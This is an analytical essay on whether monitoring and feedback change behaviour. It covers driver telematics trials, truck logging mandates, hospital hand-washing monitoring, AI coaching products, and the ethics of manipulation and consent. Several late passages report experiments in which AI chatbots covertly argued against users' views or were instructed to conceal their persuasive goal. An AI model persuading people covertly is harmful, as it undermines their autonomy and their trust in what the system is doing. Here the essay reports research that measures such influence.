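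When the researchers gave some drivers $6 a day for driving safely, speeding alerts fell by 33% and sharp braking by 17%. Owners had seen the same alerts for months without any effect, so safety improved only once someone was willing to pay for it. An employer that pays for its own crashes should have more reason to act. Mace found that accident, fuel and maintenance costs fell when vehicles belonging to the state of Utah were monitored, and absenteeism did not rise, but the study had no random assignment.

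The Kenyan researchers later tested whether payments only move bad driving to times when nobody is checking. In *Safer Driving for a Price* (Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley, 2026), a trial with 203 minibuses, an incentive scheme reduced speeding by 29% and harsh braking by 13%. Little of the bad driving shifted to other times or places, but the improvement faded quickly. The figures are close to Kelley's earlier ones and may come partly from the same drivers, so they may not be independent confirmation.

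*The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety* (Adego, Demeke and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot trial that fitted GPS devices to 50 minibuses in Addis Ababa in late 2025. The researchers posted some drivers' weekly safety results in a group chat with other drivers. Others started each week with a bonus of 1,000 birr and lost 100 birr for every case of speeding or sudden braking. The drivers in the group chat triggered perhaps one or two fewer alerts a week, while the effect of the bonus was unclear.

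The trial was very small, since the researchers randomly assigned only about two thirds of the 50 drivers and split those among three groups. Owners and drivers had also agreed to take part, so the results apply more to volunteers than to workers who can't refuse. The bonus was also flawed because a driver who triggered ten alerts by Wednesday had no more of it to lose that week.

Passengers have the strongest interest in a minibus driver being careful, and they can do some of the monitoring themselves. Adego and colleagues describe an experiment in which Habyarimana and Jack put stickers in randomly chosen Kenyan minibuses, urging passengers to speak up about dangerous driving. Insurance claims and average top speeds both fell. CRRC Georgia's *Safer Transit Options for Passengers* (2024) describes a randomised trial in Georgia that came closer to testing observation alone. Researchers told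 minibus drivers that they were being monitored and would be monitored again, and concluded that this "might make them drive a bit safer".

### Warning lights and a talk with the supervisor

An employer can also use the recordings to teach. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, compared two ways of doing so at a local trucking business and a company serving oil and gas sites. They put recorders in 315 vehicles and collected data for about two years. Some drivers got only a warning light in the cab when they did something risky. Others got the light and reviewed video of their own driving with a supervisor.

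Slides from the CDC, the US public health agency, describe the trucking part, which covered seven business locations. Five gave drivers feedback, while at the other two the devices only recorded events. After five months of recording alone, some locations used the lights for six months and then added coaching for another six.

The lights alone didn't reduce risky driving. Lights plus coaching did, and drivers also wore their seat belts more often. The improvement lasted about three months after the company stopped both, according to a summary by NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, quoted by the blog mplgovinfo (2021). Somebody must still have been recording the driving to measure this, as in the volunteer trials where improvements lasted. Truck Drivers US, a trade site, reports that serious events also stayed well below their earlier level in two fleets during the two months after a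 coaching system was removed. Only about 5% of the recorded events were more than minor, so this result may be based on few cases.

NIOSH concludes that monitoring can reduce risky driving when employers pair it with video coaching. The trucking part had only two comparison sites, so a local change such as a new manager could distort the result. The researchers also counted events per vehicle, and several people drove each one, so a site could appear to improve its drivers by moving the worst ones to other work. That could explain some of the gain, but the lights-only period suggests it doesn't explain all of it, because supervisors could have moved drivers then too.

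The reason coaching worked is less clear. Discussing a video with a supervisor explains what went wrong better than a light does, but it also shows the driver that someone who can affect their job has seen the video. The Ohio trial of ticketed teenagers left a similar doubt about the parents' role.

These results help explain why monitoring looks weaker in summaries of the research than in some of the trials. A meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance on average, and found that it raises workers' stress. Another, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), combined 233 estimates from 70 groups of workers, covering job satisfaction, stress, performance and harmful behaviour at work. An average across so many settings mixes monitoring that leads to coaching or pay with monitoring that leads to nothing. The average may also be too low where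 studies compare monitored workers with unmonitored ones, because managers watch the people they trust least. Randomised comparisons avoid this bias, so a small average effect can't be entirely due to sorting.

### Keeping to the hours and driving faster

People measured on one part of a job may neglect the rest. Economists call this the multitasking problem, and Safelite's piece rates could easily have caused it, since an installer who rushes may break the glass. Safelite responded by making installers redo bad jobs unpaid and pay for the new windscreens. It could do this because most faults showed up quickly and the company knew who had caused them. Crashes, by contrast, are rare, and a driver can speed for years without having one.

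US law limits how long truck drivers may work, and drivers used to keep their own logbooks, which they could falsify. The government then required electronic devices that record driving time, expecting the rule to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. The release describes a study by Scott, Balthrop and Miller, who combined records of millions of roadside inspections with all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

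Drivers kept to the limits on working hours better. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MH&L News, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. But crashes didn't fall among small firms and drivers who own their own trucks. Firms with two to 20 trucks had 9% more accidents, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. Citations for unsafe driving rose among firms of every size, and rose most among small and medium-sized firms that hadn't used the devices before.

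Many truck drivers are paid by the mile. Suppose a driver has a 600-mile trip and may legally drive for only 11 hours. At an average of 50 miles per hour the trip takes 12 hours, and a driver with a paper logbook could simply write down 11. An electronic device records the driving time automatically, so the driver must average almost 55 miles per hour, turn down the trip or finish it the next day. Enforcing the limit prevents an hour of tired driving but encourages speeding during the other 11. Whether the roads become safer depends on which effect is larger.

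The evidence for the speeding is stronger than the evidence for the extra crashes. Large firms that already had the devices provide a comparison, but anything else that affected small firms differently in 2018, such as demand for freight, could have changed their accident numbers. Citations also depend partly on how often police stop trucks. Balthrop says only that the rule "did not immediately achieve its goal of reducing accidents", and the data cover too short a period to show whether drivers and their customers later agreed on more realistic schedules. Even so, the forecast of 1,844 fewer crashes seems to have assumed that drivers would change only their hours.

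The Kenyan payments didn't cause this kind of shift, probably because they rewarded safe driving itself. An electronic logbook records only one cause of crashes, and it leaves drivers with the same financial reason to hurry.

### When hospitals stopped watching

Hospital staff wash their hands less than half the times that guidelines require it. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) studied what happened when hospitals began electronically recording whether individual caregivers washed their hands. The study followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*.

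KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018) reports that hand-washing compliance rose at first and then slowly declined. By the third year it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring. That was still better than before the programme, and the researchers calculated that if a hospital kept the system running, the decline would take ten years to wipe out the gain.

Some units stopped monitoring individuals but kept counting how often people used the soap and gel dispensers. Staats and colleagues found that hand washing in those units fell below its level before individual monitoring began. This is worse than the lost benefit in Jin and Vasserman's study, because patients ended up less protected than if nobody had ever monitored the staff.

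One explanation resembles de Rochambeau's account of the Liberian drivers. Caregivers who had washed their hands for their patients' sake may have come to see it as done for the monitoring system, and so had less reason to do it after the system was removed. Staff may also have taken the removal as a sign that managers no longer considered hand washing important.

But the hospitals didn't choose at random which units would stop monitoring. A new manager with other priorities might cancel the monitoring and also stop reminding people to wash their hands, and compliance would then fall even if monitoring had never weakened anyone's motivation. The researchers stress that managers have to keep supporting such a system, and that it "is not a panacea".

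## AI coaching and the claims made for it

Employers and insurers increasingly use AI to monitor people, score them and write the advice they get. More accurate scores help an insurer sort its customers even if nobody drives differently, so better AI monitoring doesn't necessarily make roads safer.

### What AI adds to monitoring

A motion sensor can register a hard brake, but a camera can also show that the driver was following too closely. Geotab (2025), which sells fleet technology, launched a camera that speaks to drivers when it detects risky habits, and reported that in a large pilot the voice helped cut tailgating by 90% and phone use by 95%. The interventions tested in the randomised trials with insurance customers reduced handheld phone use by 15–28%. Reductions as large as Geotab's are possible among employees whose managers can see every alert, but measuring how much the voice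 contributed would require a randomly chosen comparison group.

Video can also improve the risk score. Insurance Post's *AI video tech three times better than telematics at predicting risk* reports that the London company Insurevision based that figure on a three-month study of 2,850 professional drivers. If they had made claims as often as Jin and Vasserman's volunteers did without monitoring, there would have been only about 55 claims to predict. Professional drivers cover more miles and so crash more, but the figure may still rest on few crashes.

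Existing telematics scores separate drivers well by risk. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Angelica Solutions Services cites a tenfold difference in claim frequency between the highest- and lowest-scoring telematics users, and argues that the government should make telematics insurance compulsory for the first 24 months of driving. But all the drivers in that comparison had telematics, so the difference could be just as large if the device had never changed anyone's driving. It supports using the score to set prices, but is little evidence for making telematics compulsory.

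Generative AI, software that produces new text or video on request, adds low-cost messages about each driver's own trips, but it isn't clear that they help. In the Pennsylvania trial, drivers with a goal that an algorithm had picked for them did hardly better than drivers with standard feedback.

### The British trial of generated coaching

Kinnear's *From Pricing Risk to Preventing Harm*, in the programme of the UK's National Road Safety Conference (2026), describes a trial that followed 5,000 private motor insurance customers for six months. Some got short coaching messages that a generative AI system wrote from their recent driving, and the others got standard telematics feedback. The researchers compared the groups' driving and also measured personality traits and "driving mindfulness".

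Kinnear is a psychologist who works with insurers, regulators and technology companies through the consultancy Affective Mobility. The conference abstract doesn't identify the insurer or explain how customers ended up in each group, and Kinnear seems to have published no results by early December 2026. If customers could choose the AI coach, the keener ones probably did, which would bias the comparison.

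If the insurer split the customers evenly and at random, with 2,500 in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a small improvement in driving, of about 0.08 standard deviations. That is less than one point on the Pennsylvania trial's safety score, which feedback raised by about three points. A fall in crashes would be harder to detect. At the claim rate of Jin and Vasserman's volunteers, each group would make about 100 claims in six months, so the trial could reliably detect only a fall of around 40% or more.

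Even a perfect version of this trial couldn't show that monitoring works, because the insurer recorded both groups and sent both of them feedback. Suppose drivers brake hard 10 times per 100 miles when unmonitored, 8 times with standard feedback and 7.5 times with generated messages. The trial would measure only the difference between 8 and 7.5. If it found no difference, both kinds of feedback might work equally well, or neither might work at all. This is the right comparison for an insurer that already sends feedback and is deciding whether to change the wording, but a government deciding whether to promote telematics would need another group, with no feedback and preferably no device.

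### Two small studies of generated reports

*One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (Thompson, Baig and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two systems that use language models to write to drivers. In the British system, fixed rules determine which incidents and advice to include, and the model only rewords the draft. An example report tells a young man that he reached 86 mph on the motorway and warns that a driving ban could affect his independence and career. The Nigerian system sends a weekly report and a daily tip that quotes the relevant traffic law and fine.

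The British researchers recorded 30 drivers for four weeks without reports, five weeks with them and three weeks after the reports stopped. Unsafe events fell by 47%, from 43 per 100 kilometres to 23, while drivers received reports, then by another third, to 15, after the reports stopped. The reports could have had a delayed effect, but events could equally have been falling for another reason, such as a change of season or routes. Because the study had no control group, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

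In Nigeria, unsafe events among 54 drivers fell by 19%. The drivers made only 802 trips in about 25 weeks, so each driver's rate is based on roughly 15 trips. Drivers who made more trips during the programme didn't improve more. Thompson and colleagues write that the feedback was associated with safer driving, but they don't claim that it was the cause.

### How to prevent 126,000 crashes

Every total of crashes prevented comes from a model, because nobody can count crashes that didn't happen. In August 2026 Cambridge Mobile Telematics (2026), which supplies the technology behind many insurers' apps, put its total at more than 126,000 worldwide, up from 100,000 eleven months earlier. Cambridge Mobile Telematics (2025) explained that it converts high-risk drivers' percentage improvements into a 5.5% lower chance of an injury claim, then applies such reductions to US government crash data.

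The 5.5% figure appears in *Motivating Safer Driving with Telematics*, a study by the company's staff, Pinals, Kerin and colleagues. For 100,000 US drivers in various telematics programmes, they compared each driver's first four weeks with weeks 8 to 12. They had no data from before monitoring and no unmonitored drivers.

The reductions they used, 20% in phone distraction and 9% in hard braking, come from drivers who scored below 70 out of 100 in the first month and opened the app at least 20 times in the later period. About a fifth of drivers scored that low and 12% opened the app that often, so perhaps two drivers in 100 did both. Phone distraction got worse among low scorers who never opened the app.

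Results for frequent users are misleading for the same reasons as with the Driver2020 app, and here these users differed from other drivers from the start. Low scorers who later used the app most handled their phones for a median of 29 seconds per hour in the first month, against 101 seconds for those who never opened it. Their 20% improvement is therefore about six seconds per hour. Regression to the mean also contributed, since among drivers who never looked at the app, 45% of low scorers improved their scores, compared with 29% of high scorers.

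Pinals and colleagues estimated the effect on injuries from changes in braking and phone use, using about 1,500 insurance claims to work out how much more often drivers with worse habits claim. They assumed, as a footnote acknowledges, that this relationship is entirely causal. That is doubtful, because gentler braking leaves a driver's other bad habits in place. They also wrote that the 5.5% would follow if other drivers could improve as much as these keen ones did.

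Later accounts of the figure omit these conditions. The company's 2025 announcement gives the reduction in hard braking as 20%, rather than the study's 9%, but still reports a result of 5.5%. The company's own release credits the 126,000 prevented crashes to its technology as a whole, while EMARKETER's *Volvo's in-car coaching tool tackles the trust gap slowing telematics adoption* credits them to Safety Coach, a tool that Volvo and Cambridge Mobile Telematics launched on 13 August 2026.

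The total could still be too low. At the rate Jin and Vasserman estimated, 14 million drivers monitored for six months would avoid 126,000 claims, and Cambridge Mobile Telematics says it has measured more than 55 million drivers. But if the company multiplies standard percentages by the number of drivers, as its explanation suggests, the total will grow as more drivers enrol even if the feedback has no effect.

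### Motive's AI Coach

Motive sells software to firms that run vehicle fleets. According to Computer Weekly's *Motive AI Coach connected vehicle tech drives into UK*, its AI Coach picks the most serious events from a driver's week and delivers feedback in a generated video, presented by an avatar that can be a copy of someone at the driver's firm. Motive claims that this reduces the work of coaching by up to 100% while improving safety. To support the safety claim, the article cites a manager at a bus operator, who said that AI Coach helps reduce the company's incident rate.

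Motive also claims to have helped customers prevent 170,000 accidents in three years, according to Computer Weekly's *Vision 26*. That figure covers the company's whole business, so it can't be evidence for AI Coach in particular.

| Question | Cambridge Mobile Telematics, 126,000 crashes | Motive, 170,000 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who enrolled? | Drivers in telematics programmes, mostly volunteers | Firms that bought Motive's products |
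| Compared with whom? | The same drivers two months earlier | Not given |
| Measured by what? | Braking and phone use, converted into injury claims | Not given |
| For how long? | About three months per driver in the underlying study | Three years |
| Counted by whom? | The company | The company |

A firm's accidents could easily fall after it buys such a system even if the system didn't help. Some firms will buy it after an unusually bad year, when accidents would probably have fallen anyway, and a firm that cares enough to buy it may also be repairing its vehicles and hiring more carefully. Motive itself cites annual staff turnover as high as 60% at large fleets. At that rate, many of a firm's drivers will have been replaced within a year, so it is hard to tell whether drivers improved or the firm now has different ones. Lazear faced the same problem at Safelite.

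Video coaching reduced risky driving in the trial by Bell and colleagues, which is some reason to think AI coaching could help fleets. But a supervisor did the coaching in that trial, and if the supervisor's attention changed the drivers' behaviour, reducing the manager's work by 100% would remove what made the coaching effective. A fleet could test this by randomly assigning depots to coaching by an AI avatar, by a supervisor, or no coaching.

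### Trials that randomise AI feedback

Some researchers outside insurance have run this kind of comparison. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that Google ran with 13,463 users of its Fitbit activity trackers. The researchers wrote 155 messages encouraging people to walk more and randomly divided the users into four groups. One group got no messages, one got messages chosen at random, one got messages matched to their survey answers, and one got messages chosen by a learning algorithm that adjusted the content and timing to each person's responses.

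After a month, the group whose messages were chosen by the algorithm had gained 296 more steps a day than the group with no messages. In the second month the difference was 210 steps, about 4% of the starting average of 5,600. Random messages and survey-matched messages were no better than no messages, so the algorithm's choices seem to have mattered. But by the second month, the algorithm group's lead over the random-message group (147 steps) could have been due to chance.

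People who got no messages also walked about 300 steps more than before. A before-and-after study of the algorithm would therefore have shown a gain more than twice as large as the real one. The trial is weakened by the fact that its analysis covers only 57% of those enrolled. The researchers left out people whose trackers showed they were already too active or had recorded too little data, and kept a slightly smaller share of the control group (55%) than of the algorithm's group (59%).

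A chatbot coach may change how people feel more than what they do. *Bloom* (2025) describes an exercise app of the same name with a language-model coach called Beebo. For four weeks, 26 people used the full app and 28 used a version without the language model. Both groups reported similar increases in activity, and data from their watches showed no significant advantage for the chatbot group. Yet that group's satisfaction with their activity rose more (by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, against 1.0), as did their belief that the activity was doing them good. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on exercise, but a survey of the chatbot's users alone would have given favourable results.

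The longest trial, published by Mathioudakis and colleagues in 2025, compared an AI coach with human coaches in 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (blood sugar that is high but below the level of diabetes). After a year, 31.7% of those referred to an AI app and 31.9% of those referred to human coaches had met a combined goal for weight, activity and blood sugar, according to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) describes this as a similar reduction in diabetes risk, but the goal is a surrogate measure and the trial didn't count how many people developed diabetes.

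The app was better at getting people to take part. Another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, reports that 93% of people referred to the app started the programme, against 83% of those referred to human coaches, and 64% finished, against 50%. This is an advantage, given how much low uptake hurt Driver2020. But no more people reached the goal, which may mean the app did less for each person who used it. The trial had no group without coaching, so the case for the app depends on earlier evidence that the human programme works.

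*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on employees, which predates today's chatbots. A financial services company randomly chose whether AI or a manager produced the feedback for each of 265 employees and, separately, which of the two each employee was told had produced it. Employees given AI feedback performed 12.9% better than those given a manager's, and the AI pointed out more mistakes and suggested more corrections for each one. Employees told that their feedback came from AI performed 5.4% worse than those told it came from a manager, whichever had produced it. Both figures compare AI with managers, so they don't show how either kind of feedback compares with none.

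An average can also hide opposite effects. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity* describes a large randomised experiment in which an AI supervisor made the lowest-ranked sales workers more productive and the top-ranked ones less productive. An employer that gave everyone the same coach could therefore lose sales from its top-ranked workers while gaining them from its lowest-ranked.

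### How far the driving results carry over

Driving is a favourable case for AI feedback because a phone can detect each hard brake and an insurer can put a price on it. Walking is as easy to measure, but Google's trial offered no money for it, so the trial's 4% gain is probably a better guide to what messages alone can do for everyday health.

Coaching is harder when the system can't observe the behaviour well, as already happens in cars. In Nigeria, officials and drivers named tiredness and phone use among the main dangers, but the researchers left both out because the app couldn't measure them credibly. They also left out speeding because they lacked reliable digital speed limits.

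The AI coaching covered alcohol, using a model that estimates from a phone's motion data whether a driver had been drinking. In tests on 152 trips labelled by the drivers, the model missed about four in ten of the drinking trips, and about four in ten of the trips it flagged were sober. The weekly report praises drivers whom the model classifies as sober, so some drivers who had been drinking could be congratulated for not drinking.

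## Manipulation, consent and autonomy

If a monitoring programme changes how people drive, it raises the question of whether that influence was legitimate. If it only sorts people, it influences nobody, but it can still do harm because some people pay more or lose their cover, and all of them give up some privacy.

Transparency can reduce manipulation without changing who pays more. If an insurer published the weights in its score and explained the purpose of every message, drivers would have little reason to feel tricked, but a nurse who drives home at 3 a.m. on Sundays would still pay more than a colleague on the day shift.

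The randomised trials help show which objection matters more in a given case. The Illinois wellness programme changed almost nothing about how employees lived, so it can hardly have overridden many of their choices. The stronger complaint against such a programme is that its rewards go mostly to people who were already better paid and cheaper to insure. Driving programmes are open to both objections because they appear to change behaviour and sort people.

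### Hidden influence and open nudges

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting the decision. Persuasion, by contrast, openly offers reasons, and coercion openly removes options until only one makes sense. A manipulator may lie, play on guilt, or hint that everyone else has already agreed.

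On this account, manipulation harms autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions. Autonomous people can think a choice through and, on reflection, accept the reasons behind it as their own. Hidden influence interferes with both, even when the manipulator means well. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who subtly induces another person to eat better, exercise and work hard. The target becomes healthier but no longer understands their own behaviour. Susser and colleagues accept that the benefit can outweigh this harm, for example when someone's life is in immediate danger, but expect such cases to be rare.

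*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to the view that manipulation reduces autonomy, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs to test that claim. The trials of driver feedback measured braking, speed and phone use, so they can't settle whether the feedback reduced drivers' autonomy.

Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. A man who sulks until his family gives in seems manipulative even though they all know what he is doing. On one view, influence is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. That definition could cover a leaderboard that a company designed purely to keep customers opening its app, even if every customer understood how it worked. Susser and colleagues reply that people like the sulking man have usually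 tried to hide their strategy and failed.

The best-known defence of influencing people for their own good comes from legal scholar Cass Sunstein and economist Richard Thaler. They define a nudge as a deliberate change to the setting in which people choose, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. They argue that no setting is neutral. An insurer's app has to open on some screen and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so the designer might as well choose an arrangement that helps people. Sunstein adds that people must remain free to choose otherwise, that officials should be willing to defend their nudges in public, and that a good nudge leaves people better off by their own standards.

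Susser and colleagues accept part of this defence. They don't object to nutrition labels, which give people information and time to think. But they think putting salad at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it works best on customers who don't notice.

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) examines nudges that software adjusts to each person. A cafeteria shelf looks the same to everyone, but an app can record how each user responds and change what it shows them. Yeung calls the result a "highly personalised choice environment" and, as IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* explains, regards it as a threat to freedom. Sunstein's defence is weaker here because customers can inspect a shelf together and complain about it, while users of an adaptive app each see something different, which may have changed by the next day. Yeung also doubts that the usual privacy notice is an adequate safeguard.

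### A score, a beep and a tailored message

The weekly feedback in the Pennsylvania trial was not manipulative by these standards. Drivers knew an app was recording them, saw which habits had lowered their scores, and knew better scores would earn more money. The payment was an open reason to change, and drivers who didn't want the money could ignore the texts.

Describing an incentive as a loss is a less clear-cut case. Delgado and colleagues told some drivers in the Snapshot trial that they would lose money if they used their phones too much, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The drivers could see the sum and the rule, but not why the researchers had worded it as a loss. The wording uses a weakness in how people make decisions, but does so to help drivers avoid a habit that could kill someone.

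An undisclosed formula is a more serious problem in ordinary insurance programmes. The Pennsylvania score, for example, was far too lenient about phone use. Nobody intended to deceive these drivers, so it wasn't manipulation, but the score probably left many of them with a worse understanding of their own driving. To respect its customers' judgement, an insurer would need to disclose its formula and make sure the score is accurate.

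A beep after a hard brake works faster than deliberation, but the driver hears it, knows what set it off and can take it into account, as with a seat belt chime. Truck drivers are more likely to object to who else receives the alert. If a manager also receives a video clip, the beep is a threat to the driver's job as well as a reminder. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation doesn't cover a threat that the driver knows about, so any objection to it has to concern the employer's power.

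The case for calling a message manipulative is strongest when software secretly tailors it to the recipient's personality. Suppose an insurer works out from a customer's phone that she is anxious, and sends her descriptions of crashes late on Sunday evenings, when she is most likely to dwell on them. A vain customer gets a flattering ranking instead. Neither knows why the insurer chose their message. Susser and colleagues would similarly condemn a psychiatrist's advert shown only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day they feel worst.

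A system that tailors messages to each person may not be worth building. Argyle (2025) found that political messages from an AI changed attitudes, but that tailoring them to the individual added little compared with a single generic message. In Google's walking trial, messages matched to survey answers did no better than no messages. The British trial of generated coaching measured drivers' personality traits but based its messages on their recent driving.

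But Google's learning algorithm did raise step counts, and it is closer to what Yeung describes. It learned from each person's responses, so it didn't need a theory of anyone's personality. A company using such a system might not know whether a message worked by informing people or by making them feel guilty, which would make honest disclosure difficult.

The same technique can also be acceptable in one programme and objectionable in another. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber reminds drivers who try to stop work how close they are to an earnings target. The target may be arbitrary, such as $330 for a driver who has earned $320. Drivers in Pennsylvania also had targets chosen by somebody else, but those targets served the drivers' safety. Uber's reminder serves the company's interest in having plenty of cars available, and it keeps people driving after they had decided to go home.

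### Small effects

The gains from feedback in Pennsylvania and from Google's messages were modest, so one could argue that the influence is too weak to worry about.

The best recent evidence for this reply concerns politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up over eight weeks. The second was an ordinary chatbot, and the third was the same except for a single conversation at the end in which it openly tried to persuade the user. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is about 1 percentage point compared with 21.

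Hidden influence was therefore about a tenth as strong as open influence, even after eight weeks. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. This should somewhat reassure anyone worried that AI could secretly change people's views.

But this result is about opinions, and it may not carry over to a driving app, which tries to change behaviour. The covert chatbot could act only when the user raised the topic, whereas a monitoring app records every trip and can respond each time. What the app records can also affect what the driver pays. And drivers don't need to change their opinions to brake earlier, because almost everyone already agrees that safe driving is good.

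Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested the link between opinion and behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Of the versions of the AI tested, the one that gave people facts changed opinions most and raised signing least, though still by 16 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who already supported it.

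Drivers who want to put the phone down but don't are in much the same position as those supporters, so a weak effect on their opinions is poor evidence that a system can't change what they do. The lack of correlation is uncertain, since one experiment compared only 15 versions of the AI and the other only eight, too few to rule out a moderate link. Participants were also paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes less effort than changing how one drives every day.

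People's opinions of advice can also overstate its effect on what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot's advice as much more convincing than a human's, but the average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The chatbot had no instructions to persuade anyone, and it agreed with people far more often than the human advisers did, which may be why they rated its advice more highly.

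A small average effect on conduct can hide large effects on a few people, and a shift of one percentage point among a million customers is still 10,000 people. In their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues argue that a manipulative practice is wrong whether or not it works, because people want to make up their own minds and not just get the right result. They quote the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, who would rather choose the furniture for his own flat even if a decorator would do it better.

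A failed attempt at manipulation can still be wrong, but it usually does less damage, so it is reasonable to worry about it less. But small effects also weaken the case for the programme. If a hidden technique hardly changes behaviour, an insurer or employer that defends it by pointing to lives saved has little benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

### Does influence survive disclosure?

One way to test whether an influence was hidden is to reveal its purpose and see how much of the effect remains. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, did this with 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy. The chatbot moved people who saw no notice by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no difference (13.1 points), probably because at least 98% of each group already knew it was AI. The effect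 fell to 6.3 points when the notice also gave the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal.

*Just the Facts* (2026) seems to conflict with this. Telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken its effect, which was about 9 points with the warning and 11 without. But the margin of error allows for a loss of up to about 6 points, so the warning might have halved the effect here too. The notices also differed, and people may object less to an attempt to persuade them than to an attempt to hide the persuasion.

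Drivers in the trials knew what the feedback was for and improved anyway, so its effect did not depend on hiding its purpose. Employers may be more tempted to hide the fact that feedback comes from AI. In the experiment by Tong, Jia and colleagues, employees did worse when they were told this, so a firm that disclosed it would lose part of the benefit.

### The price of refusing

Most insurers ask for consent, and a discount is an ordinary reason to give it. But whether the offer is a discount for joining or a penalty for refusing depends on the standard price, which the insurer sets. If the insurer raises that price by $50 and then offers $50 off for monitoring, volunteers pay what they paid before and refusers pay a $50 penalty, even though the offer is presented as a discount.

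Other customers' choices can raise the price of refusing monitoring, even if the insurer isn't trying to. Suppose a competitive insurer has equal numbers of drivers who cost it $500, $600, $700 and $800 a year. Without monitoring, everyone pays the average, $650. The insurer then offers to charge monitored drivers what they cost, and every driver dislikes monitoring as much as losing $93, the average in Jin and Vasserman's study. The $500 drivers would save $150, so they join. The $600 drivers would save only $50, so at first they refuse. But without the $500 drivers, the average cost of unmonitored drivers rises to $700, and so does their price, so the $600 drivers would now save $100 and they join too.

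But once the $500 drivers leave the common pool, the average cost of those remaining is $700. Joining would now save the $600 drivers $100, so they join too. The average rises again, to $750. The $700 drivers could save $50 by joining, but that isn't enough for them, so they stay out and pay $50 more than they cost. The insurer can't distinguish them from the $800 drivers, so it in effect treats their wish for privacy as a sign of bad driving.

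The same thing happens to people who refuse for reasons unrelated to driving, such as a woman who is hiding from a former partner and doesn't want any company to hold a record of where she lives. She would be formally free to refuse, but the price of refusing would depend on how many other people consent. So far that price has been low, since most safe drivers also refuse. It would rise if monitoring became the norm, and under Aviva's proposal for compulsory telematics, new drivers could refuse only by not driving.

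### When an employer charges for privacy

American regulators have had to decide how large a penalty can be before consent stops being voluntary. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a wellness programme can ask employees for medical information only if taking part is voluntary. In 2016 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, decided that a programme could still count as voluntary if refusing cost an employee up to 30% of the price of individual health cover, or about $1,800 a year at the time. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued the commission over the rule.

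In August 2017 the federal judge in *AARP v. EEOC* ruled that the commission had not adequately justified its 30% limit on incentives. The commission had borrowed the figure from health insurance rules with a different purpose, and had not considered how a penalty of that size would affect people on low incomes. Public commenters had warned that it would double what most employees paid for their health insurance. The judge later struck down the incentive rules, with effect from the start of 2019.

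The court did not say how large a penalty would be acceptable. In January 2021 the commission proposed allowing only token rewards, such as a water bottle, but withdrew the proposal within weeks. Meanwhile, Yale University was charging some employees $25 a week if they stayed out of its wellness programme, and in 2022 it agreed to settle their lawsuit for $1.29 million.

The randomised trials are relevant to this dispute, although their results came after the judge's decision. Neither the Illinois trial nor the BJ's trial found a measurable improvement in health, so an employer with a similar programme cannot justify a penalty for staying out by arguing that taking part improves health. Without that justification, the penalty is a charge for keeping one's medical information private, and in Illinois the lowest-paid employees were among those more likely to stay out.

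Many monitored workers never get a choice. In the Liberian trial, managers chose which drivers to track and picked the ones they trusted least. Asking workers to sign a consent form would not change much, because a worker who needs the job will sign. European data protection regulators therefore consider employees' consent rarely valid, and employers usually have to show that monitoring serves a legitimate purpose they couldn't achieve less intrusively.

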